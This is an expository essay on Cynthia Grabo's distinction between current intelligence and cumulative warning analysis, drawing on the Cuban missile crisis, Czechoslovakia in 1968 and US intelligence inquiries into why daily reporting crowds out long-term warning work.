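# Current Intelligence and Cumulative Warning Analysis

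## Grabo's distinction and its origins

Current intelligence and cumulative warning analysis are two ways of analysing the same information about a possible threat. Current intelligence reports the latest developments and interprets them for the short term, usually in a daily product. Cumulative warning analysis records and dates small signs over weeks and months, and reviews them together as new ones arrive, to judge whether someone is preparing an attack or another hostile act. The contrast owes much to Cynthia Grabo, a US government analyst who specialised in warning for three decades. Grabo (2002) wrote, "Warning is cumulative, not merely current," in *Anticipating Surprise*, the condensed public edition of a classified textbook she had written thirty years earlier.

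The word "merely" is important because Grabo accepts that warning needs timely information. Analysts who fall behind on incoming reports may miss a critical item, and even a brief delay has sometimes contributed to a wrong conclusion. But she denies that the newest item is usually the most useful. A report that arrives this morning may matter only because it connects with something an analyst read weeks ago, or because it resolves doubts about a fragment filed months ago. Late news of an old event can also be useful. If an army moved ammunition to the border in spring and word of it arrives in summer, the item is too old for a daily bulletin, but it may show that preparations have gone further than anyone had thought.

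Grabo holds that a long list of signs does not necessarily amount to a warning. She compares such a list to courtroom testimony, where a heavily documented case may fail and a few facts may convince a jury. She also allows for exceptions, such as the Hungarian revolt of 1956, which broke out so suddenly that warning analysis and current analysis were more or less the same work. Her claim is about threats that take time to prepare, where a state has to mobilise troops, move supplies and commit its leaders before it can strike.

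### The terms

A small military example can illustrate most of the vocabulary: a state issues new identity cards to its army reservists. Grabo (1972) writes in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* that the cards may mean a call-up is coming, and that the call-up may in turn mean partial mobilisation or only routine refresher training. The cards may also reflect only a change of procedure. To extend her example, suppose the cards go out in March, the army calls up reservists near one border in May, and it takes trucks from civilian firms in June.

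Basic intelligence is long-lasting reference knowledge. Here it covers how the state mobilises its army, including the terms of the reserve law, whether reservists normally get notice by post or a sudden summons at night, and how many civilian trucks a division needs. Few people ask for such facts in a quiet year, but in a crisis analysts need them to judge whether a summons at night is alarming or ordinary.

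In current intelligence, an analyst reports one morning in May that the call-up has begun and comments on what it probably means for the coming days.

Warning intelligence is analysis meant to judge whether a hostile action or other serious threat is in preparation, and to tell decision-makers in time. In the example, a warning analyst would consider the cards, the call-up, the trucks and the reserve law together and ask whether the state is getting ready to attack its neighbour. Warning intelligence is distinguished by its purpose, since a warning can appear in a daily bulletin, a long estimate or a publication of its own. Grabo treats it as an axiom that warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that he has been warned.

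The range of threats the term is meant to cover has changed. The 1972 handbook largely confined it to military action by communist states and to conflicts in which they might become involved. In *Warning Intelligence*, a short 1987 monograph, Grabo acknowledged newer subjects such as oil supply, drug trafficking and cheating on arms control agreements, but left most of that work to specialists and kept the term mainly for military threats. The 2002 edition of the handbook replaced communist states with hostile ones and added terrorism.

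Sources also disagree somewhat about the warning analyst's temperament. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an article from the CIA's professional journal, describes the warning analyst as someone who tests outside possibilities and contemplates "worst case" situations, while current intelligence analysts look for the enemy's actual intentions in the short run. Grabo rejected the idea that the warning analyst's job was to assume the worst. She argued that an office that always offered the most alarming interpretation would lose credibility, but that it must still report an unlikely danger when the consequences would be disastrous.

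An indicator is a step that an actor would or might take before the event analysts are watching for. An indication is information suggesting that such a step is under way. "Calls up reservists" is an indicator when analysts write it down in advance, on the lists that guide collectors and analysts, and the report in May of a call-up is an indication. Grabo complained that many people used "indicator" for both the expected step and the information that it was occurring.

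Almost anything can serve as an indication, including a photograph, a diplomatic note or the absence of something expected. It can be positive, negative or ambiguous. Grabo counts a troop build-up on a border as a positive indication of preparation for possible conflict. If there is no sign of mobilisation or unusual demands for transport at the same time, that is probably a negative indication, suggesting that action is not imminent. An offer to negotiate is ambiguous because it may be sincere or a way to gain time. Grabo calls developments such as the reservists' cards "indications of indications".

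Strategic and tactical warning differ mainly in what the recipient can still do. If analysts judge in June that an attack is probable, the threatened government has strategic warning, with time to mobilise or seek a settlement. If a frontier post sees armoured columns approaching in August, the local commander has tactical warning and can do little except fight. For Grabo, strategic warning is a judgement that action is probable, with no date required. The US military's dictionary tied the term to notice that hostilities "may be imminent". She found this unrealistic, since a government with evidence of preparations would be unlikely to delay its decisions until the attack seemed about to begin.

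Usage has become even more varied since then. In *(Re)defining Warning*, a survey of definitions for the National Intelligence University, Proctor (2023) found that some writers separate strategic from tactical warning by lead time, with one putting strategic warning at six months to two years. Others separate them by breadth (the whole threat landscape against a specific incident), by the resources available to meet the threat, or by the seniority of the person warned. Grabo's 1987 monograph avoids most of these difficulties by defining strategic warning as warning early enough for decision-makers to take countermeasures. How early that is depends on the countermeasure. If a government needs eight weeks to call up its reserves, a judgement that arrives six weeks before an attack is not strategic warning for that purpose.

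### From the first lists to the published handbook

Military intelligence services tried to anticipate enemy attacks long before anyone spoke of warning intelligence, but it became a separate speciality in the late 1940s. Americans had learned from Pearl Harbor that a war could begin with a devastating surprise attack and no declaration. The Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948 made it seem possible that another war could begin the same way. Grabo repeats, but does not vouch for, a story that President Truman grew tired of conflicting reports about Soviet plans and asked who was keeping track of all these indications. At about that time, US and British agencies began to draw up indicator lists.

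By early 1949 at least two American groups were compiling indications of communist plans in Europe and Asia. One met periodically under the CIA and drew on several agencies, and the other was part of Army intelligence. By spring 1950 both were gravely concerned by the number of indications that some aggressive action was coming. Their reports were informal and circulated narrowly, and Grabo thought policymakers probably never saw them.

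North Korea attacked South Korea on 25 June 1950. Within weeks the US Army was chairing a weekly meeting of the three services, soon joined by the State Department, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI. In January 1951 this group formally became the Watch Committee, responsible for judging each week whether to expect hostile action. The Army supplied most of its research until 1954, when a reorganisation gave it a full-time interagency staff, the National Indications Center. In 1975 the government discontinued the committee and cut the research staff substantially.

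Grabo's career closely follows the same dates. Army intelligence recruited her soon after Pearl Harbor, when she was a graduate student at the University of Chicago. She specialised in strategic warning from 1949, served as a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee throughout its existence, and then moved to its successor, the Strategic Warning Staff. She retired in December 1979 according to the biographical note in her 1987 monograph, or in 1980 according to the preface to the 2002 book.

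She wrote the handbook in her own time. According to its opening note, it was not an official project and did not necessarily represent any agency's views. Its chapters are dated from 1970 onwards. The Defense Intelligence Agency printed the first volume as a secret document in 1972, and two more classified volumes followed in autumn 1972 and in 1974. Her 1987 monograph, published by the Association of Former Intelligence Officers (AFIO), summarized the argument for the public. In 2002 the Joint Military Intelligence College issued *Anticipating Surprise*, which condenses the three volumes into one. The CIA released a declassified copy of the first volume the same year, and a later commercial edition restored the handbook's fuller set of chapters.

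Proctor ranks Grabo among the earliest and most influential scholars of warning, but her publications are closer to one witness's repeated account than to several confirmations of her thesis. The comparison of warning with current intelligence in the 2002 book follows the 1972 chapter almost word for word, and the monograph restates it. Grabo had access to classified records and personal experience of crises from Korea to Czechoslovakia, but she was also defending her own profession. Both editions of the textbook open with an anecdote about a meeting at which someone recalled that indications analysts had correctly forecast the North Korean attack and the later Chinese intervention. A newcomer answered that they could not have done a very good job, because no one had believed them. Grabo took the remark as a fair summary of her problem, though a sceptic could take it as a reason to look for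 evidence from people who had not made the forecasts.

### Two claims

Her short sentence about warning combines a claim about evidence with a claim about organisations.

The analytical claim is that reading old and new evidence together supports better judgements than reading the latest evidence alone. In Grabo's words, the best warning analysis comes from "a detailed and continuing review of all information" that may be relevant, going back weeks and months, together with a solid knowledge of how the adversary operates. One reason is that later items give meaning to earlier ones. The March report on the reservists' cards means little when it arrives but more in June, after the call-up and the trucks, if someone has kept it.

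Another reason is that preparations do not build up evenly towards the day of attack. *Strategic Warning*, Grabo's article on timing, describes a widely held belief that evidence becomes better and more plentiful as the hour approaches. Her handbook gives a case that does not fit this belief well. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May, and waited there for more than three months. According to a defector, troops in one regiment received their basic load of ammunition on 9 May and then had to give it back. Some of the most telling evidence about those units was therefore months old when the invasion began.

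A single case like this illustrates the analytical claim but does not establish it. A fair test would compare judgements made from the full file with judgements made from recent reports, across many crises, including those in which ominous signs accumulated but no attack came. The file would have to include the rumours and irrelevant items that analysts faced at the time. Grabo warned that retrospective studies that omit such material can give very inaccurate results. There are also few cases to study. In 1972 she counted only a dozen or so problems from the previous twenty years that deserved study, and observed that an analyst might meet a live one only once or twice in a career.

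The institutional claim is that intelligence organisations come to favour the latest evidence. Grabo argues that when managers prize speed, in-depth work loses ground "both in the allocation of personnel and in prestige", and situation-room displays of the newest reports replace cumulative analysis. It then becomes easy to believe that information more than a day old has little value for warning. Testing the institutional claim requires evidence about staffing, careers, publication outlets and how analysts spend their time. Neither a perfect forecasting record nor a missed attack would settle whether it is true.

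The institutional claim conflicts with official doctrine. An introduction to an essay by Davis, a long-serving CIA specialist in analytic method, cites the conviction of the agency's Directorate of Intelligence that "every analyst is a warning analyst" and that sound general practice is the best assurance of good warning. On that view, an organisation need not choose between current work and warning, because competent people will do both. Grabo wanted some analysts to have no daily reporting duties. Yet she conceded that current and warning analysis were not very different on most days, and that separate warning analysis was often unnecessary but occasionally desperately needed.

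Warning suffers in the way Grabo describes only where both claims hold. If the latest reports usually contain all that matters, an agency that concentrates on them loses nothing. If agencies protect their long-term analysts, the analytical claim is only advice about method. Even where both claims hold, other causes can produce the same failure. Grabo's 2002 book lists excessive preoccupation with current intelligence as one of nine common impediments to warning, alongside preconceptions, reluctance to alarm superiors and the fear of being wrong. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, she asked a senior intelligence officer why, with so much evidence at hand, nobody had been willing to judge an invasion probable. He blamed the fear of being wrong, which better files would not have cured, and Grabo agreed with his explanation.

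## What daily reporting leaves out

The editors of a daily intelligence bulletin have limited space and a deadline, and they start again the next morning. The March report that a state has issued new identity cards to its reservists reaches an analyst along with dozens of other items, and she can file it, discard it or draft a paragraph about it. A draft competes with that day's coups, speeches and border clashes, and a supervisor may cut it. Where several agencies share the bulletin, analysts in the other agencies must also agree to the wording. If the paragraph runs on Tuesday, the editors won't run it again unless there is fresh news about the cards. If they drop it on Tuesday, it is less likely to run on Wednesday because it is a day older.

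The need for agreement between agencies can be enough to delay a report by days. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review for the agency's director, describes a dispute between the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency over Soviet shipping to the island. The dispute kept the first item on the build-up out of the Central Intelligence Bulletin, which needed the other agencies' approval, from 3 to 9 August 1962. The CIA needed no such approval for the President's Intelligence Checklist, a daily brief for the President and a few advisers. On 4 August it used the Checklist to tell him that eleven Soviet ships were heading to Havana and that it strongly suspected they carried arms.

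### Why editors omit an indication

Grabo gives several reasons why current intelligence analysts leave possible indications out of their daily reports. She draws them from her own experience and does not say how often each applies.

Some items are too tenuous to print alone. In April 1962, US intelligence intercepted a personal message to a Russian in Cuba who had previously been at a Soviet missile test range. According to Lehman, the CIA did not think it solid or important enough to publish by itself. That was reasonable, since one man's move proves little. But if editors apply the same test to every item, they could reject twenty such fragments one at a time over four months without anyone asking whether twenty was a surprising number.

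Other items contradict each other. One traveller sees army trucks heading for the border, and another says the trucks were bringing in the harvest. A writer with two hours until deadline cannot resolve the contradiction and will probably leave both reports out. Such caution can be justified. The CIA's files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, and Lehman found that all of them were false or mistaken. In mid-August 1962 the agency told its current analysts not to publish anything about missile bases there until photographic interpreters had checked it. Printing every rumour would have made the bulletin worse, but someone still had to keep the rumours on file.

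Daily reports may also leave out an item that is true and important because it is no longer new. Grabo adds that when analysts accept that a military unit has moved, perhaps months after the event, their summaries often omit the date of the move. A reader may then mistake a spring deployment for a recent one and fail to connect it with other events that spring.

Daily reports sometimes leave items out because there are too many to include. In September 1962, the CIA distributed more than 800 reports on activities inside Cuba, more than any daily could have carried. Grabo notes in her 1987 monograph that analysts who summarise for senior officials in a crisis cannot consider every fragment, so they may convey a general impression of the evidence instead.

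Daily reporting also leaves out items that make a poor story. The identity cards are an example, since they involve no explosion or leader's speech. An absence is even harder to write up. If an army does not hold its usual autumn exercise, that may be revealing, but it does not become news on any particular day.

Unlike the other reasons for leaving items out, secrecy can remove strong evidence. Grabo observes that the items too highly classified for the usual publications are sometimes the most important ones. A bulletin that omits the weakest material out of caution can therefore also lack some of the strongest.

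The standard for printing an item also changes with the mood of the office. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, supervisors forwarded fragments to the White House that they would normally never have sent, including some that analysts could not interpret. Officials surprised by the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia worried long afterward that Romania would be next, despite almost no evidence of a Soviet build-up on the Romanian border. Published indications may therefore increase because editors have become more nervous, even if the adversary is doing nothing new.

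### The lull before an attack

Even a bulletin that printed every new indication could mislead its readers shortly before an attack, because there might be no new ones to print. Warning analysts said "warning ran out for us" when the signs had stopped appearing ten days or two weeks before the attack.

Grabo explains that the most visible preparations tend to come early. Moving whole divisions and their supplies is hard to hide and may begin weeks or months ahead. Once the forces are in place, the remaining steps are holding staff conferences, inspecting troops, issuing ammunition and giving the final orders. These require little open activity, and troops can make their last moves at night and under radio silence.

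A force that is ready may still wait. Grabo cites figures from Barton Whaley, who studied deception and surprise in war. Of 162 operations with a planned date, about 44 percent started late, 5 percent early and 51 percent on schedule. Weather and administrative problems were the most common causes of delay. Leaders may also hold off because they hope the threat alone will make the other side give in.

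An invented example shows how this affects a reader who follows only the news. Suppose a state prepares for ten weeks and attacks in the eleventh, and each new indication reveals one separate preparation. Occasionally the state reverses a preparation, for instance by sending some reservists home.

| Week | New indications | Preparations reversed | Preparations still in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
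| 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 21 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 27 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 31 |

Each figure in the last column is the previous week's figure plus the new indications, minus the reversals. The state has 21 preparations in place in week 4 and 31 in week 9, but someone who judged the danger by the number of new indications would worry most in week 4 and relax by week 9. The total falls only when the state undoes something, so in a quiet week an analyst needs to find out whether the reservists have gone home and the trucks have gone back to their owners.

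The running total counts identity cards and ammunition equally, and it will overstate the danger if analysts miss the reversals. The same 31 preparations could also be part of a bluff or a large exercise. The table therefore shows only that a lack of new indications is no reason to think the danger has passed, not that the lull is itself a sign of attack.

Czechoslovakia in 1968 followed this pattern fairly closely. The Soviet deployments looked complete by about 1 August, and US intelligence judged the forces highly ready to invade. The Soviet and Czechoslovak governments then reached a shaky political agreement. Almost at once, Grabo writes, US assessments put less stress on the Soviet ability to invade, although the forces stayed in place and their capability was growing. The forces invaded less than three weeks after the deployments looked complete.

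Analysts covering Laos once stopped printing a correct forecast that they still believed. In the autumn of 1969 they saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plain of Jars unusually early in the season, and from the first week of October they forecast a major offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it after readers had begun to question it because no offensive had come. They renewed it in mid-January after new evidence came in, and the offensive began in mid-February.

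Grabo says that lulls occur in many cases but gives no count. In August 1939 the signs of war multiplied until any newspaper reader could see that war was coming. In Hungary in 1956 the Soviet Union compressed its preparations into a few days, leaving little time for a lull.

A report of "no change" also needs careful reading. *The President's Intelligence Checklist 27 October 1962* (CIA, 1962) reported that the previous day's photographs showed "no change in the pace of construction" in Cuba, but steady construction meant more was in place each day.

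### "Situation normal"

On most days the agencies had nothing alarming to report about most countries. They might state that the situation was generally normal, with forces in their usual locations and at a low state of readiness. Grabo warns that such statements may rest on very superficial knowledge of what is happening that day. They would usually be correct even if analysts had no current information, because "about 95 percent of the time things really are pretty normal."

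When a daily report says that conditions are normal, readers tend to assume that considerable evidence supports the statement, and that analysts who can tell when things are normal will also notice when they are not. A long run of correct reports strengthens both assumptions.

The 95 percent is an experienced analyst's rough estimate, but an example shows why it matters. If an office prints "situation normal" on 1,000 consecutive days without reading any reports, and 50 of those days are abnormal, it is right on 950 days, or 95 percent of the time, but misses every abnormal day. A second office reads its reports and raises an alarm on 40 of the 50 abnormal days, but also on 60 of the 950 normal days. It is right on 930 days, or 93 percent of the time, so by this measure it does worse than the office that reads nothing.

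To judge how well an office warns, one needs to know what share of the abnormal days it caught and how often it raised a false alarm. The overall hit rate mostly reflects how rare abnormal days are, and it becomes even less informative as they become rarer. Grabo suggests that a real warning crisis comes perhaps twice a decade. If each lasted a month, a bulletin that always denied there was a crisis would be right on more than 98 percent of days.

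An absence of reporting has the same weakness. Grabo points out that agencies might go for months or years without printing anything about whether China would attack its offshore islands in the Taiwan Strait. This amounted to a judgement that nothing was going to happen, which was probably correct. But when an item is missing, a reader cannot tell whether an analyst checked that week and found nothing or did not check.

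Good sources do not entirely remove the problem. US collection in East Berlin was thought better than anywhere else in the communist world, and analysts expected some leak of any major plan. In the summer of 1961 they studied the available indications carefully, but these did not suggest that East Germany would close the border between the city's sectors. When it did so on 13 August, the surprise was almost total.

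### The missiles in the week of 15 October 1962

Investigators who want to know what an agency knew before a crisis often begin with its daily publications. Grabo accepted this as a starting point but warned that investigators would not find the whole story there. Her extreme example is one week in the Cuban missile crisis.

On 15 October 1962, photographic interpreters found Soviet medium-range missiles in pictures that a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft had taken over Cuba the day before. The President learned of the missiles on the 16th and announced the discovery on the 22nd. Until then, the US agencies could not mention the missiles in any of their usual publications, so someone who had only those publications would conclude that the agencies had found nothing.

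On 19 October 1962, two interagency committees and the National Photographic Interpretation Center reported in *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* that at least one Soviet missile regiment was deployed near San Cristobal, with eight missiles at each of its two launch sites. The next day they added, in *Supplement 1 to Joint Evaluation*, that the Soviets might now be able to launch some missiles from four sites within about eight hours. CIA's *Part II Crisis October 16 28 Documents 46 107* lists a special estimate, a White House briefing and several memoranda from 19 to 21 October. The evidence from that week is in these papers, which went to a small number of people.

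Restrictions on publishing began well before the discovery. CIA's *Handling of Raw Intelligence Information During Cuban Arms Build-up*, a report by the agency's inspector general, dates a ban on publishing intelligence about offensive weapons in Cuba to 6 September. Lehman says the ban was meant to prevent leaks that would limit the President's freedom to act. The inspector general writes that only the President could lift it. Lehman's review attributes the ban to the heads of the intelligence agencies, but his covering note mentions his attempt "to write around the President's role."

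The ban did not cover the Checklist, but it reported little more than the other dailies did. Its writers took most of their Cuban material from a CIA summary that the ban did cover. The inspector general counted at least eight widely distributed reports from September and early October that publications might have carried without the ban. None appeared in the Checklist. He found nothing in the Checklist that even hinted at an offensive build-up, though Lehman notes that the 11 October issue reported crates for Soviet IL-28 bombers.

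The two reviews differ somewhat on how much harm the ban did. The inspector general thought it prolonged scepticism about offensive missiles until the last moment, and that printing an item in late September might have changed some minds. Lehman thought that without it the President would at most have heard of suspicious activity near San Cristobal slightly more than a week earlier. Both reviews agree that analysts did not ignore the unpublished reports, two of which helped bring about the flight that found the missiles. So an item's absence from the dailies was poor evidence that nobody had noticed it.

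Daily issues can also mislead when read in isolation. After the CIA released the series in 2015, The Washington Times (2015) reported that, according to Kennedy's brief of 18 October, seven of twelve potential launch sites "now have missiles on launcher". The newspaper took these to be the missiles at the centre of the crisis, but the item probably concerned anti-aircraft missiles, which the Soviets had been installing since August. The supplement of 20 October listed only four medium-range sites, with an estimated launch time of about eight hours.

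Agencies can also misuse their back issues. Grabo writes that after a crisis, an agency may collect the ominous phrases from several weeks of its publications to show that it gave warning. The phrases look impressive together, but a busy official who read them one at a time, deep in long factual articles, may not have felt warned.

### What daily reporting does well

Daily reporting is still necessary. Grabo writes that in a developing crisis, current publications and briefings are normally the main way evidence relevant to warning reaches decision-makers. Watch centres support them with round-the-clock staff and their own fast communications, and can quickly alert the right analyst or official. For a coup, a kidnapping or a revolt that breaks out overnight, speed matters most, and there may be no long record to consult.

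Daily reports on Cuba were often fast. A U-2 photographed western Cuba on 29 August 1962, and by 31 August the President's Checklist had reported at least seven anti-aircraft missile sites there. In late October its writers could describe photographs taken the previous day.

They also kept count when they chose to. On 4 August they reported eleven ships on the way to Havana. On 27 September they told the President that their "running account" of Soviet cargo voyages to Cuba since mid-July had passed 100, and that about 85 of the ships had probably carried military equipment. The count took up only two sentences in a daily brief, but someone must have been tallying the ships since July.

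## Why current work crowds out warning, and the remedies tried

The count of Soviet voyages to Cuba in 1962 shows that an office with a daily deadline can also keep a long record if someone has time for it. Grabo's claim about institutions implies that in most offices nobody will have that time. The causes are mostly ordinary features of office life, and they can have this effect even where managers value warning.

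### What takes the time

A daily publication comes out whether or not its writers have finished thinking. If an analyst misses the deadline for her item, her supervisor knows within hours, but probably nobody will notice if she doesn't reread the March report on the reservists' identity cards. She can always put that off until the next day, but she will have another deadline then.

The WMD Commission's *Analysis* (2005), a chapter in the report of a US inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, describes an extreme case. An analyst working on Iraq told the commission that demand for current intelligence had become so acute that he gave up long-term research, and then stopped reading his own incoming reports. He left them to a junior colleague with no expertise in Iraqi weapons, who picked out what looked interesting. This is especially bad for cumulative work, because the person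 deciding which new reports matter does not know the old ones.

Officials' questions add to the load of current work. A senior intelligence officer told the commission that policymakers who read about a subject will often ask about it, which leads to more reporting on it. The staff of the President's Daily Brief, the agencies' short daily publication for the President, also favoured topics that had interested him the last time they came up. Slower subjects drop out because no one has asked about them, even if no one has decided that they are unimportant.

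The Senate's Church Committee had described similar habits three decades earlier in *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976). It said that Presidents and Secretaries of State had too often relished the role of "crisis managers", moving from one serious issue to the next while careful long-range analysis tended to wait. Senior officials were also asking to receive raw reports directly, so analysts felt they had to compete with those reports on speed.

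Officials have good reasons to want current reporting. They have to answer allies and instruct ambassadors this week, and a study that arrives after the decision is no use to them. Several told the WMD Commission that they read the Daily Brief mainly to keep up with what the President was hearing, which makes sense if he may ask them about it. They also cannot prepare for everything. Jack Davis (2002), the CIA specialist on method, points out in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* that spending resources on a threat that never materialises may mean neglecting another. Davis (2003) also reported that a senior policymaker was indignant, believing that analysts issued periodic warnings to meet weekly deadlines and quotas.

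Career incentives also favour current work. The WMD Commission found that agencies often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they wrote rather than for depth. Under that system, an analyst who writes 60 short items in a year does better than a colleague who writes 10 and spends the rest of her time correcting dates in an old file, even if the corrected file later reveals a mobilisation.

The Church Committee found a different problem at the CIA, which promoted its best junior analysts into management and had almost no posts consisting mainly of analysis among its several hundred most senior. The agency replied that supervisors were still analysts because they reviewed and criticised their juniors' work. This is a fair point about drafting, since an experienced supervisor can improve a paragraph in ten minutes. It is less convincing for warning, where much depends on one person remembering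 information received months ago.

Agencies also invested heavily in moving information faster. After the Cuban missile crisis, the CIA set up a round-the-clock operations centre, which grew over the next ten years, largely because of the Vietnam War. By 1987 all the major agencies had similar centres. Grabo thought the agencies were well equipped to exchange information quickly, and that there would be few problems if warning required nothing else.

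The tools for finding old information did not always keep up with collection. The Church Committee contrasted the intensive effort on new collection methods with the relatively little research on analysis. It credited the CIA's reference service with some of the world's most sophisticated storage and retrieval systems, though that passage draws mainly on a paper the CIA supplied. In 2005 the WMD Commission found analysts using keyword searches that did not rank results by relevance, although public search engines already did so routinely. An analyst with such tools might learn of a call-up within minutes but need an afternoon to find the report about the cards.

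### The surge in a crisis

These pressures all worsen in a crisis because much more material arrives. Grabo wrote that only people who have worked a live crisis can appreciate the volume. Collectors try to report everything, and new sources appear, including foreign governments, journalists, helpful citizens, psychics and cranks. Reports that seem to confirm one another may all have the same origin. Analysts can spend a great deal of time on false reports, particularly sensational ones that have caught their superiors' attention.

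A 1994 CIA study, cited by the WMD Commission, found that analysts scanned an average of 200 to 300 documents in two hours each day to find reports worth writing about. At 250 documents, that is about 29 seconds each. If the flow rose tenfold, an analyst reading at the same speed would need 20 hours a day just to scan. She would have to skim faster, skip more, or share the work with people who had not been following the subject.

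Meanwhile, the analyst's superiors want more assessments, meetings and answers. Grabo says analysts in this position lack the time to retrieve reports from days or weeks earlier, even from a computer database, and have to rely on memory.

This does the most harm once the call-up has begun and the army is taking trucks, because the old reports are then most useful. An analyst now has specific questions to check against them, such as whether the identity cards went only to men in the border districts and whether army inspectors visited the trucking firms in April.

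The number of possible connections also grows as more items arrive. With 300 old items and 10 new ones, there are 3,000 ways to pair an old item with a new one, and with 100 new ones there are 30,000. Most of these pairs would be pointless and no one would check them all, but the analyst has less time to look for the ones that matter.

Agencies often respond to a crisis by moving people. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), a team of former senior intelligence officers, reviewed the intelligence work on Iraq in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*. They found that crisis task forces and single-issue centres take experts from the regional offices, which seldom get them back. The task force can then read more reports, but the regional office has fewer people to use its months of background. They also found that most writing in a crisis consists of memos, briefs and items for daily publications,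 which arrive piecemeal and give readers no context for seemingly unrelated information.

### What official inquiries found

Grabo was defending her own profession, so inquiries by others are a better test of her institutional claim. In a section titled "The 'Current Events' Syndrome", the Church Committee found that current intelligence took up much of the resources of the CIA's Intelligence Directorate, which wrote the agency's finished analysis. Policymakers wanted more coverage of more topics, and the directorate had come to treat much of its research in the same day-to-day way. Long-range problems got less interest and fewer resources.

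The committee also described "incremental analysis", a tendency to focus on the latest piece of information without systematically considering the accumulated evidence. Grabo made much the same complaint. But the committee said only that "some observers" believed crisis warning had suffered, and its only example concerns a long-term trend rather than an attack. According to the Cunningham Report of 1966, the CIA's China specialists in the early 1960s had so many broadcasts and other daily reports to absorb that they did not adequately consider the slowly developing dispute between China and the Soviet Union.

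Nearly thirty years later, managers and analysts throughout the agencies told the WMD Commission that they could not find time for long-term research. The commission thought the Daily Brief contributed to this, because strategic and technical subjects were hard to fit into its short articles and analysts were likely to conclude from their absence that such work mattered less. It also worried that a series of short "hot news" items affects readers differently from a longer piece that contains the same information and explains how the reports are related.

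Kerr and colleagues judged that the move from in-depth analysis to short-term products was perhaps the most significant change in analysis after the Cold War. They found papers on a broad range of Iraqi subjects but no attempt to combine them into a wider understanding of the country. Among the methods they criticised, however, they gave most weight to the uncritical acceptance of established assumptions. The mistaken judgements about Iraq's weapons relied heavily on information from before late 1998, so keeping older material does not help much unless analysts also question it.

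Most of this evidence is testimony or the judgement of experienced reviewers. The inquiries published few relevant figures, and none measures how much warning work the agencies lost to current reporting.

| Published figure | Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| In the mid-1970s, 54 percent of posts in the CIA's Intelligence Directorate were in production, 28 percent in processing and 18 percent in collection | Church Committee | How the production posts divided between daily and longer work |
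| About 40 to 50 analysts worked in the Office of Political Research, which the CIA tried to keep out of routine current work | Church Committee | How many analysts elsewhere had similar protection |
| The number of analysts fell by more than 33 percent from the late 1980s through most of the 1990s | WMD Commission | Whether long-term work lost more people than daily work |
| Analysts scanned 200 to 300 documents in two hours each day | WMD Commission, citing the 1994 CIA study | How much time they spent on older reports |

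The commission put further statistics on the demand for current intelligence in its classified report, so better measurements may exist. Jack Davis's informed impression was that the CIA kept a rough balance between tactical and strategic work at least through the 1980s, if both were defined generously. The cuts of the 1990s then seemed to him to fall much more sharply on strategic warning and in-depth analysis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence leaders moved still more analysts into tactical warning.

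In 1974 the CIA moved at least a few people towards deeper work by creating the Office of Political Research and drawing some of its staff from the Office of Current Intelligence. But in the same year it ended the National Intelligence Surveys for lack of resources. These were reference works on foreign countries that a warning analyst might well have needed in the next crisis.

The inquiries broadly agree, but they are not fully independent. The WMD Commission cited the Church Committee and acknowledged that it was following "a well-worn path". In addition, many of its witnesses were analysts describing their own working conditions, and analysts who want more time for research have a reason to say they need it.

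The sources also disagree somewhat about the Cold War. Grabo complained in 1972 that current intelligence was displacing deeper work, and the Church Committee agreed in 1976, yet Kerr and colleagues later described the Cold War as a period of rigour and deep understanding. They may have been thinking mainly of research on Soviet forces, which could be strong even when cumulative warning was weak. A five-year study of Soviet missile production is in-depth work, but it does not require analysts to keep reassessing whether the Soviet Union is preparing an attack. The inquiries are therefore fairly good evidence that daily work displaces research, but weaker evidence that it displaces warning in particular.

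### A separate staff or a duty for every analyst

Grabo's remedy was to free some analysts from daily reporting so that they could examine indications in depth. If deadlines and requests usually take priority over rereading, the rereading has to be done by analysts who have neither. But she thought it a mistake to leave warning to a few specialists, because a collector or an expert on some obscure basic subject may be the first to see that something abnormal is happening.

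In his 1969 article *A Watchman for All Seasons*, Euan Davis saw less difference between the two jobs. He considered a warning analyst to be a current intelligence analyst with instructions to review the same information "from a different perspective". His example was an imaginary country, Great Frusina, that threatens a small neighbour that has a defence pact with the US. The current intelligence analysts study the Frusinian leaders' political motives, how long their logistics will take and how many units are exercising near the border.

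The warning analyst asks whether the quarrel could be cover for a surprise attack on the United States. He wants to know how many Frusinian submarines have left their normal areas, what state the heavy bombers are in, and whether anyone is crating art treasures and moving them out of the capital. The neighbour has no bomber or missile that could reach the capital, so anyone protecting the art may expect retaliation from a stronger enemy.

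According to Euan Davis, the warning analyst needs no mysterious skill. This analyst usually works alongside the current analysts, always uses the same information and often depends on their help. But thinking about indications is his only duty, while the current analysts have others. Euan Davis is closer to Grabo than his definition suggests, since both wanted someone whose whole job was warning.

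Jack Davis wanted to assign most strategic warning to the regular analytic units, partly because a separate warning staff may become isolated. In the regular units, a warning analyst would be close to the subject experts, their databases and their contacts among policymakers. Davis wanted more analysts with better warning skills, without a more complex organisation chart. His subject overlaps only partly with Grabo's, because by strategic warning he meant helping officials decide which general dangers deserve preparation, often before there are any specific indicators to file.

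Alarmism is another risk. Even Euan Davis, who wanted warning analysts to consider the worst case, thought that one who only cried "Wolf" would not help policymakers. The WMD Commission similarly worried that a single office with sole responsibility for dissenting views might lose credibility over time, become an unattractive place to work and develop its own biases. Unlike such an office, a warning staff can report that nothing is wrong, but it may find that harder if its budget depends on having something to warn about.

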